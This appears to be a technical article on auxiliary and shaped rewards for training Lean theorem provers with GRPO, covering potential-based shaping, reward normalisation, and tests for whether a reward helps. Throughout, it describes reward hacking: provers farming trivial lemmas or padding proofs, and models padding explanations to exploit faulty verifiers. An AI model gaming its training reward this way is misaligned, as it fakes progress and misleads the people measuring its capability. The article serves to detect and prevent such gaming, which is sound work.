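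- Harmless training: an actual training run, with limited compute, ends with a prover at least as good as one trained on the final reward alone.

The kernel guarantees only soundness. A policy that learns to answer every theorem with fifteen trivial lemmas is useless as a prover, even though the kernel accepts nothing false. The guarantee also covers only the formal statement, which may itself be flawed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an audit of five benchmarks for formal proving with 4,833 findings, including statements that are vacuously true and statements that have no proof. It also mentions an earlier survey, which argued that checkable rewards practically eliminate gaming because a policy cannot trick a proof checker. That is a good argument for soundness, but it does not extend to an auxiliary reward that the prover can earn without a finished proof.

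Whether an added reward preserves the best policy is a separate question from whether it harms training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two questions about a modified reward: whether its best policy is still best for the original task, and whether it makes learning easier. Mathematicians have answered the first question for some kinds of reward, but there is much less theory on the second. Kim and Yun's tactic scores are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy, yet the provers trained with them did no worse than those trained with the final reward alone.

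### The shaping theorem

The best-known guarantee that added rewards leave the optimum unchanged was developed after simpler bonuses failed. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an experiment in which a simulated bicycle was rewarded for driving towards a goal but not penalized for driving away. It drove in circles around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each step towards the goal adds 3. One step forward and one step back give a total of 1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal.

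Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the discounted change in the score at every step from s to s′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The best policy stays the same for any choice of Φ. The theorem's converse is that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy score highest in some environment, and the designer can't rule this out without knowing more about the environment.

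For an attempt that passes through states s₀ to s_N, the proof takes one line. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the discounted rewards, where R_i is the original reward at step i:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\big(R_i+\gamma\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\big)=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i R_i+\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials between the first and last states cancel, as they did for a critic's scores. If Φ(s_N) is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every attempt at a theorem. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this preserves the order of all policies.

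Suppose a prover proves three lemmas and then fails to prove the theorem. The potential is 0.2 for each proved lemma, and γ = 1.

| Event | Potential afterwards | Plain bonus | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proves the first lemma | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Proves the second lemma | 0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Proves the third lemma | 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Ends without a proof | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Total | | 0.6 | 0 |

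Shaping gives the same 0.6 as the bonus but subtracts it at the end. If the prover had proved the theorem, the reward for the last step would have been 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, for a total of 1. The reward of 3 for fifteen trivial lemmas would also be subtracted at the end.

### Why the potential must be zero at the end

The guarantee fails if the added reward is not taken back at the end of the episode. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. The good one has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the bad one has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Entering the good ending gives a total of 100 + 10γ and entering the bad one gives 1,000γ, so training favors the bad ending whenever γ is above about 0.1.

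The potential must be zero at the end of every attempt, including one that reaches the time limit or runs out of tokens, so that the last step subtracts all the shaping reward added earlier. Simply giving no shaping reward on the last step would let the prover in the lemma example keep the whole 0.6. A state that ends one attempt can still have its usual potential in another attempt that continues from it.

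Any constant would work in place of zero when γ = 1. When γ is below 1, a constant c adds γᴺc to the total, so a positive c rewards the prover for ending early.

A potential that comes from a critic raises a further problem, because retraining the critic changes its scores. Suppose a state had a potential of 0.6 when the prover entered it, and the retrained critic scores it at 0.4. Charging the new score on the way out would leave the prover with 0.2. The form that keeps the guarantee, in Bahrpeyma's notation, is

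$$F = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s')-\Phi_k(s)$$

where k numbers the versions of the potential. The prover repays each state at the score it received for it. Software that stores old attempts and reuses them after the critic has changed can easily break this rule.

### Why shaping disappears from a total score

As the discussion of critics showed, the cancellation that makes shaping safe also removes its effect under ordinary GRPO, so the model still learns nothing when all attempts fail. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that, with a zero final potential, all attempts that miss the goal get the same return. Its method does not set the final potential to zero, so it loses the guarantee that shaping is safe.

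A small mistake with the discount can make matters worse. Suppose the designer uses γ = 0.99 in the shaping formula but sums the rewards without discounting them. The three lemmas then earn 0.198, 0.196 and 0.194, and the failure subtracts 0.6, so the total is −0.012 instead of zero. An attempt with no lemmas gets exactly zero. In a group of four where the other three attempts prove no lemmas, GRPO would turn this difference into an advantage of −1.73 for the attempt that made the most progress.

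Shaping can help only if training credits individual steps, and *VeriGate* (2026) observes that GRPO has no explicit mechanism for this. The simplest method is to credit each step with all the reward that follows it. With γ = 1, a step taken from state s then gets the final reward minus Φ(s). In the failed attempt above, the three lemmas get 0, −0.2 and −0.4, and the last step gets −0.6. No lemma earns positive credit, and the later steps get most of the negative credit. On average, the update has the same direction as without shaping, but it may be less noisy if Φ is close to the chance of success.

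A lemma gets its +0.2 at once only if training estimates the remaining reward with a critic instead of waiting to observe it. Let V(s) be the expected reward from state s without shaping. Klassen's slides show that shaping changes this to V(s) − Φ(s). With γ = 1, the advantage of a step that brings no final reward is therefore

$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\big(V(s')-\Phi(s')\big)-\big(V(s)-\Phi(s)\big)=V(s')-V(s)$$

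Shaping again makes no difference with a perfect critic, but with a new critic that still predicts zero everywhere, the lemma gets +0.2. Shaping therefore helps early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate, if the potential is roughly right.

### Are tactic scores a kind of shaping?

Kim and Yun's method avoids the problem of total scores by giving each tactic its own score. In an appendix, they interpret these scores as an approximation to shaping, with the chance of completing a valid proof as the ideal potential. The table compares the scores with shaping for an invented failed proof that begins with a 25% chance of success.

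| Tactic | Chance of success afterwards | Ideal shaping reward | Kim and Yun's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, runs without error | 40% | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Second, runs without error | 70% | +0.30 | −0.05 |
| Third, fails | 0 | −0.70 | −0.10 |
| Fourth, runs without error | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

Kim and Yun's scores rank tactics before the error above the failing one, as ideal scores would. But their scores spread small penalties over the whole proof, while ideal scores would reward good early tactics, put nearly all the penalty on the failing tactic and give no weight to what follows.

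To connect the two, the appendix sets the potential to zero at the end of an attempt and works backwards, choosing each earlier potential so that the differences equal the tactic scores. This construction works for any list of numbers, including a bonus of 0.1 for each of fifteen trivial lemmas, so it cannot show that a reward is safe.

The potentials also conflict between attempts. In the failed proof above, the scores add up to −0.30, so the starting state must have a potential of +0.30. In a valid proof with four tactics, they add up to 4, so the same state must have a potential of −4. The shaping theorem requires each state to have one potential, whatever happens later. Kim and Yun's scores cannot satisfy this because they depend on whether the whole proof succeeds.

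The appendix's model also assumes that tactics which run without error never lower the chance of success. Dead ends are an exception. In `product_form`, `use a, b` runs without error but reduces the chance to zero. The case for the method therefore rests on its measured gains.

### Why a cap below 1 is not enough

Designers often keep the auxiliary reward below 1 so that a valid proof always scores higher than a failure. This ranks finished attempts correctly, but the policy must select an approach before the result is available.

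Suppose a real attempt at a hard theorem has a 5% chance of earning a reward of 1 and otherwise earns nothing, so it earns 0.05 on average. The policy could earn ten times as much by farming the auxiliary reward, that is, by collecting a guaranteed 0.5 without trying to prove the theorem.

More generally, let a real attempt succeed with probability p and collect an average auxiliary reward of a. Let farming succeed with probability q, usually near zero, and collect b. Farming pays more whenever

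$$q+b>p+a,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad b-a>p-q$$

If real attempts also collect an average of 0.3 from honest lemmas, they still earn 0.35 to 0.5 less than farming. Farming earns more whenever the extra auxiliary reward it brings exceeds the expected final reward it gives up by proving fewer theorems.

This leads to a limit on the damage. Let p* be the highest success rate that any policy can reach, and let the auxiliary reward lie between 0 and c. The policy that earns the most combined reward has some success rate p̂. It earns at most p̂ + c, while the best prover earns at least p*, so

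$$\hat p\ \ge\ p^*-c$$

If the designer pays the auxiliary reward only on valid proofs, the best-paid policy earns at most p̂(1 + c), which gives

$$\hat p\ \ge\ \frac{p^*}{1+c}$$

The table shows how low the success rate of the best-paid policy could fall under each rule.

| Best possible success rate | Paid on every attempt, c = 0.5 | Paid on every attempt, c = 0.01 | Paid only on valid proofs, c = 0.5 |
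|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 59% | 40% |
| 5% | 0 | 4% | 3.3% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.33% |

If every attempt can earn an added reward of up to 0.01, the prover can stop proving all the theorems it proves less than 1% of the time, which are the ones the designer wanted a richer reward for. The same cap looks harmless on ordinary theorems. Giving the added reward only to valid proofs limits the loss to a fixed proportion, however hard the theorem is.

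### How GRPO magnifies a small bonus

These limits describe the best-paid policy. GRPO can do more harm on the way there because, as with lemma bonuses, dividing by the standard deviation makes a tiny reward count as much as a large one. Take a group of four failed attempts in which one earns an auxiliary reward of 0.01. The mean is 0.0025 and the standard deviation is 0.00433, so that attempt's advantage is

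$$\frac{0.01-0.0025}{0.00433}=1.73$$

A reward of 0.5 gives the same 1.73, and so does a lone valid proof under a pass-or-fail reward.

Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as in the formula in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). With a constant of 0.0001, the reward of 0.01 still produces an advantage of 1.69. (Some software divides by G − 1 instead of G when it calculates the standard deviation. Both bonuses then give 1.5.)

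The effect matters most on hard theorems, because groups in which every attempt fails are common there, particularly when the groups are small:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of 4 that all fail |
|---|---|
| 25% | 32% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 1% | 96% |

Kim and Yun used groups of four. Their training theorems came from a collection of an earlier prover's proofs, so whole groups probably failed less often than they would on unsolved theorems.

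Normalisation also changes the farming inequality. Suppose three attempts in a group farm 0.01 each and the fourth is a real attempt that succeeds with probability p. The real attempt's advantage is +1.73 if it succeeds and −1.73 if it fails, because it is then the only one without the bonus. Its average advantage is 1.73(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, even though its average reward is higher than farming's whenever p is above 1%. Farming can also spread from a single attempt, because one farming attempt among three real ones gets a positive advantage on average when the real ones succeed less than about a third of the time.

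The same division magnifies errors in a critic's scores. According to *RAGEN-2* (2026), the unavoidable noise in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so a tenfold smaller standard deviation means a hundredfold more noise, other things being equal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of a model's answers when the reward came from a noisy learned model, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise.

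Without the division, the bonus of 0.01 gets an advantage of 0.0075, while a lone valid proof gets 0.75. Removing the division restores the protection that a small bonus was supposed to offer, but it can make the bonus ineffective. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of the model's outputs had the right format, but without the division none did.

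### Six ways to combine the rewards

The simplest rule is to add the auxiliary reward to the final reward. A designer can also give the auxiliary reward only to valid proofs, use it only to break ties between attempts with the same final reward, normalise the two rewards separately, phase out the auxiliary reward during training, or use it only to guide a search. The table shows how much of the auxiliary signal each rule keeps under GRPO.

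| Rule | When every attempt fails | When some attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | All of it, at full strength however small the bonus | In proportion to its size |
| Payment only on valid proofs | Nothing | Differences between valid proofs |
| Tie-breaking | All of it, at full strength | Small differences among valid proofs and among failures |
| Separate normalisation | All of it, at a strength set by its weight | The same |
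| Fading out | All of it early, nothing after the end of the fade | The same |
| Search only | Nothing, but a better search may find a proof | Nothing |

Every rule that keeps a training signal when all attempts fail also lets the prover increase its reward in those cases without getting better at proving theorems. This is unavoidable with one score per attempt, because when no attempt is valid, the signal has to rank the failures by something other than validity, and the quality of the ranking depends on the measure used.

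Tie-breaking never ranks a failed attempt above a valid proof, as a sum can. But in a group without a valid proof, all the attempts tie, so the auxiliary reward alone determines their ranking. A designer using the auxiliary reward for proof length or style should therefore break ties only among valid proofs.

Liu and colleagues propose normalising each reward separately because summing them first loses information. With two attempts and two pass-or-fail rewards, the totals (0, 1) and (0, 2) give the same advantages, even though the second attempt earned one reward in the first case and both in the second. Their method, GDPO, calculates an advantage for each reward within the group, adds these advantages and rescales the sum over the whole batch.

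The method has a serious drawback for theorem proving. The table gives the advantages, before the last rescaling, for a group with one valid proof that earns no auxiliary reward, one failure that gets 0.01 by gaming the auxiliary reward, and two other failures.

| Attempt | Sum, then GRPO | Separate, equal weights | Separate, auxiliary weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proof | +1.73 | +1.15 | +1.67 |
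| Failure that farms 0.01 | −0.56 | +1.15 | −0.40 |
| Each other failure | −0.59 | −1.15 | −0.64 |

With equal weights, the farming attempt gets the same advantage as the valid proof. Giving the bonus a weight of 0.1 fixes this and also reduces the farming attempt's advantage to 0.17 in a group where every attempt fails. Shrinking the bonus in a summed reward would not reduce the advantage in such a group. But if nearly every group in the batch fails, the final rescaling can undo much of the reduction from the lower weight.

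Lower weights have not always worked. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems with known answers, using one reward for correct answers and another for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Length is much easier to control than correctness, and reducing the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often responses exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers made a bigger difference. The table shows results on AIME, a competition for American high-school students.

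| Training | Correct answers | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Sum, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Sum, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Separate normalisation, any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Separate normalisation, only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

In three of the four versions, the model's success rate on hard problems was lower after training than before. The comparison did not include a run rewarded for correctness alone, so it can't show how much of the loss came from the length reward. On four other benchmarks, giving the length reward only to correct answers changed accuracy by less than two points, while adding it to the correctness reward slightly lowered accuracy on three of them.

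*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports worse results with separate normalisation. Four variants of a method with that design all failed to beat a simpler baseline, and the paper concludes that designers should give auxiliary rewards only for correct outputs. The conclusion is sensible, but the runs are poor evidence for it. One crashed or was unstable, and another, which already restricted its auxiliary rewards in this way, ran out of memory.

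Fading out an added reward aims to provide extra signal early in training without changing which policy is ultimately best. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm that reduces the shaping reward until, by the end of training, the best policy is the same as under the original reward. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 similarly applied its consistency reward only in the early steps of training.

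Under GRPO, though, reducing a bonus from 0.5 to 0.01 doesn't change the advantages in a group where every attempt fails, because normalisation scales them back up. The designer has to fade the auxiliary advantage after normalisation or switch the bonus off. Removing the bonus makes the optimum correct, but the policy may never reach it if it has already learned to collect the bonus on hard theorems without really trying to prove them, because it will rarely find the proofs that would correct this habit.

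### Pass-or-fail only, or a denser signal

The argument for using only the final reward is that it needs no assumptions about what progress looks like. A designer can reduce sparsity with easier theorems, larger groups of attempts and better search, while all the training reward still depends on valid proofs. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the Olympiad with a critic and a penalty for each tactic, but it trained only on successful attempts. The measured gains from denser rewards in Lean are also small, at an extra point or two on MiniF2F, considering the work of protecting those rewards from gaming.

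Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO reinforces whatever the checker accepts, including what it accepts by mistake, and that a mistake does the most harm when the policy can learn to trigger it. Auxiliary rewards call for caution because they give the policy more mistakes to trigger. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues built QEDCartographer without hand-made rewards for the same reason.

The argument for denser signals starts with theorems that the other remedies cannot help prove. If the prover succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it needs about 6,900 attempts to have a 50% chance of finding a proof. Training on easier theorems helps only if someone can find ones that teach the missing step. Failed attempts also contain information, since one that proves four of five useful lemmas is better than one that proves none. Discarding that information also has a downside, and small gains from the first crude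 scoring rules do not show that better rules would gain little.

Denser signals also have theoretical support. If the potential equals the expected reward under the best policy, the agent can see the best next step at once, which makes learning easy. Ng and colleagues gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals. In one of their test problems, an agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. Lemmas could serve as similar subgoals in a proof, but a prover chooses its own lemmas and can choose useless ones, whereas the flags were a fixed and necessary part of the task.

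People disagree about added rewards largely because they have different theorems in mind. On theorems that the prover sometimes proves, the final reward already separates good attempts from bad ones, and a denser signal adds risk for little gain. On theorems that it never proves, every attempt gets the same final reward, so even an imperfect measure of progress might help. But a flawed measure is also most dangerous there, because there are no valid proofs to outscore the attempts that exploit it. Training on each lemma as a separate theorem, as ProD-RL does, is an attractive compromise. It extracts some signal from failed attempts, and each reward still depends on a complete, checked proof, but the prover can be rewarded for proving lemmas that are true but useless.

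## Testing whether an added reward helps or is being gamed

A designer can settle much of this disagreement for a particular reward by experiment. The easiest test is to score a few hand-written proofs with the reward before training. If the reward passes, the designer can train provers with and without it and compare how many theorems they prove.

### Scripted provers

A scripted prover is a short program that writes the same kind of output for every theorem. It needs no model, so a designer can run it against the reward code in minutes. These outputs would test a reward for lemmas or tactics:

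| Output | Proves the theorem | Auxiliary reward it should get |
|---|---|---|
| `sorry` alone | no | 0 |
| Fifteen lemmas such as 1 + 1 = 2, then `sorry` | no | 0 |
| A lemma that restates the theorem, left unproved, and a one-line derivation from it | no | 0 |
| Twenty harmless tactics, then an error | no | Same as the error alone |
| Failing tactics, each wrapped in `try` | no | Same as without `try` |
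| A known proof with one substantial lemma left unproved | no | More than any output above |
| The complete known proof | yes | Enough to keep its total reward above every failure's |
| The same proof padded with unused lemmas and harmless tactics | yes | No more than the unpadded proof |

The genuine partial proof matters as much as the tricks, because a reward that is always zero would pass every other row. Outputs that should get zero should get exactly zero, since GRPO can turn even a tiny bonus into a large advantage. The designer should therefore also check each output's advantage in a group of ordinary failures.

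### Seven faulty verifiers

The best evidence that such an audit predicts training results comes from outside theorem proving. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain the decisions of access-control policies. Each policy is an executable list of rules that allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features decided each case. The exact reward is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excess length or naming the wrong decision, where P is the share of cited features that matter and R is the share of a sufficient reason that the explanation covers.

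The researchers built seven kinds of faulty verifier and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. The exact verifier also scored every attempt, without affecting the training. They also measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it gives the worse of two prepared texts the higher score, with ties counting as half. This measurement requires no trained model. The table gives selection errors on the kind of policies used in training. The researchers measured these after the training runs but before repeating the experiment. An audit on other policies before training had given broadly similar figures.

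The model started with an exact score of 0.73 on 96 held-out cases. Where a cell has two numbers, they are results from two runs. The verifier's own score comes from training cases, so it differs from the held-out score even for the exact verifier.

| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Its own final score | Exact final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Sufficiency: pays if the cited features settle the decision, however many are irrelevant | 0.21 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.64 |
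| Recall: pays for covering the deciding features and ignores the rest | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Outcome: checks only the stated decision | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.19 | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Confuses related features | 0.04 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.07 | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.88, 0.84 |
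| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The level of the training reward did not reliably indicate harm. It ended at 1.00 with both the sufficiency verifier and the language model, but only the sufficiency verifier made the model being trained worse. The verifier with a missing rule gave scores as low as 0.46 but did almost no harm, because it still ranked explanations nearly correctly.

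With the sufficiency verifier, the model learned to pad its explanations, going from five or six cited features to about eight. The explanations also became shorter, so a monitor that tracked only length would have missed the padding. The outcome verifier failed because nearly every attempt named the right decision and earned full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

In a fit made after these runs, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low, for the same amount of ranking error reaching the updates. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The sufficiency verifier lowered the exact score in all ten replication runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of the original 0.22, so the size of the damage is hard to predict.

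A small pilot that finds no harm with a weak prover may not show that the reward is safe for a stronger one. In one replication, the sufficiency verifier lowered the performance of a weakly prepared Phi-3.5-mini model by only 0.02, which is within the error, but lowered it by 0.09 after longer supervised training.

This experiment did not involve theorem proving, but its mechanism applies there too, because a plain lemma count, like the sufficiency verifier, does not penalize irrelevant extras. Its numbers do not transfer to Lean, which has no exact score for an unfinished proof. The result for the outcome verifier is also not an argument against pass-or-fail rewards in Lean, where the goal is a valid proof.

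A designer can approximate the audit by removing different amounts from known proofs, adding padding to some of them, and measuring the selection error on pairs of the resulting failed proofs. A pass-or-fail reward has an error of 0.5 because it scores both proofs in every pair the same. An auxiliary reward should have a much lower error, and its remaining errors should come from underrating real progress rather than overrating padding.

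### A fair comparison

The main experiment needs a baseline that differs only in the reward.

1. Train a pass-or-fail baseline from the same starting model, with the same theorems, attempts and checking budget. If the auxiliary reward needs extra computation, give the baseline the same amount as additional attempts.
2. Train a control in which software shuffles the auxiliary scores among the failed attempts. If the control does as well as the real reward, the content of the signal is not what helps.
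3. Repeat each version with at least three random seeds, preferably five, for the full planned length.
4. Remove the auxiliary reward at evaluation and count only proofs that the kernel accepts.
5. Measure pass@k at small and large k, on held-out theorems grouped by difficulty.

Short pilots can miss gaming because its timing varies. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes and defined onset as the point when half of a model's attempts exploited one. Models that exploited the loophole more often at the start did not always reach onset sooner. Even an estimate from five complete runs of a recipe differed from the median onset of five further runs by 24% on average. Onset came earlier with more attempts per problem, which is a problem because adding attempts is a standard remedy for sparse rewards.

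Several values of k are necessary because a prover can improve at one and get worse at another. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an extreme example. Model A has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. B is far ahead at k = 1, but with many attempts and a reliable checker, A solves everything and B stays at 50%. One sample of 512 attempts per theorem is enough to measure every smaller k as well, because the attempts can be split into chunks, as He and colleagues did.

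The designer should sort theorems into difficulty groups using attempts by the starting model that are separate from the baseline attempts. A theorem with a 2% success rate fails all of 32 attempts 52% of the time. If those failed attempts also served as the baseline, an unchanged prover would appear to gain 48% of such theorems when given 32 new attempts. Results on small groups are also noisy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that pass@1 on small sets of competition problems had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across evaluation seeds.

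### How large a gain must be on MiniF2F

Suppose two provers each prove about 58% of MiniF2F's 244 test theorems. Wang found that, for many pairs of language models answering the same questions once each, the standard error of the difference is close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.58\times0.42}{244}}\approx 3.2\text{ points}$$

A difference significant at the usual 5% level must be about 1.96 times as large, which is 6.2 points or 15 theorems.

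This rule may overestimate how often two versions of one prover disagree when each gets many attempts per theorem. The sign test instead uses the observed disagreements, which are the theorems that only one version proves. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one. The table shows how uneven the split must be to be unlikely by chance.

| Theorems only one prover proves | Smallest significant split | Gain |
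|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 4.1 points |
| 40 | 27 to 13 | 5.7 points |
| 60 | 39 to 21 | 7.4 points |

Gains of one to three points are about two to seven theorems. A gain of five theorems (2.0 points) can never be significant at the 5% level in a single evaluation, because even five wins and no losses have a probability of 6.25% in a two-sided test. A gain of six is significant only if the new prover loses none of the theorems the old one proved, and a gain of seven only if it loses at most one. Most reported gains of this size, including Kim and Yun's gain of about three theorems over the final reward alone, are therefore too small to establish an improvement from one evaluation, though the reward may still have helped.

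Averaging repeated evaluations makes smaller gains detectable. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, averaging lowers the smallest detectable gain from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. But repeated evaluations of one trained model do not show how much the result depends on the training run. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the scores of coding models with 7 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points across training seeds. If the standard deviation is 1.0 points, a gain must be about 2.3 points to be detectable with three seeds per method, or about 1.5 points with five.

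Modest gains can pass this test. *SD-Search* (2026) retrained three search agents with five seeds each. Its own agent beat one rival on every seed, by 2.4 points on average, but scored about the same as the other. Variation between seeds can also be much larger. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the differences between three seeds exceeded the effect of every change to the data or training recipe, so designers should measure the variation in their own set-up.

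More test theorems also help. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the smallest detectable effect before running a test. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points, a designer needs about 4,800 theorems under Wang's rule, or 1,600 if the provers disagree on only 8% of them. MiniF2F is too small for this, but a large translated collection can provide enough theorems. He and colleagues found MiniF2F too inconsistent at their scale and relied mainly on 200 theorems held out from their training collection, though that is too few to detect small gains.

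### What to log during training

A single curve for the total reward can hide gaming, so the training software should record the parts separately.

| Measure | If the reward helps | If the prover is gaming it |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary reward | Rises | Rises |
| Kernel pass rate on a fixed set of held-out theorems | Rises faster than the baseline's | Stays flat or falls |
| Groups in which every attempt fails | Become rarer | Stay as common |
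| Lemmas per proof | Change along with the pass rate | Increase on their own |
| Lemmas removable without breaking the proof | Stay rare | Become common |
| Length of failed attempts | Changes little | Grows through padding, or collapses as the prover gives up |
| Repeated proof states | Become rarer | Become common |

The main warning sign is an auxiliary reward that rises while the kernel pass rate stays flat. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and recommends looking first at the reward's components. Kim and Yun plotted the final and tactic rewards separately, and the two rose together when both were used.

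The pass rate must be measured on a fixed set of theorems, because a curriculum that keeps adding harder ones can hold the training pass rate flat while the prover improves. Progress on lemmas can also come before progress on whole theorems, so the designer should decide in advance how long to wait for the pass rate to rise. Meanwhile, the designer should read the failed attempts with the highest auxiliary rewards. If most of them contain padding, the reward is being gamed and the designer can stop waiting.

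### Keep, move to search or drop

Before comparing the trained provers, the designer should decide the smallest gain worth having. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If the evaluation finds a difference between two samples from the baseline, the evaluation needs repair.

- **Keep** the signal in the training reward if it passes the scripted tests, the kernel pass rate beats the baseline's by the chosen margin across seeds at equal compute, and the logs show no gaming. It should also cause no clear loss at large k or on hard theorems.
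- **Move it to search only** if it fails any of these conditions but a search guided by it proves more theorems than an unguided search with the same compute.
- **Drop** it if it helps neither training nor search.

If the training result is inconclusive, the added reward should be treated as failing the first rule, because the pass-or-fail baseline is simpler and gives the prover less to exploit. An added reward that leaves the average unchanged can still be worth keeping if it lets the prover solve theorems that the baseline never proves. This applies only if the same held-out theorems become provable in several training runs and the baseline still fails on them with equal compute.
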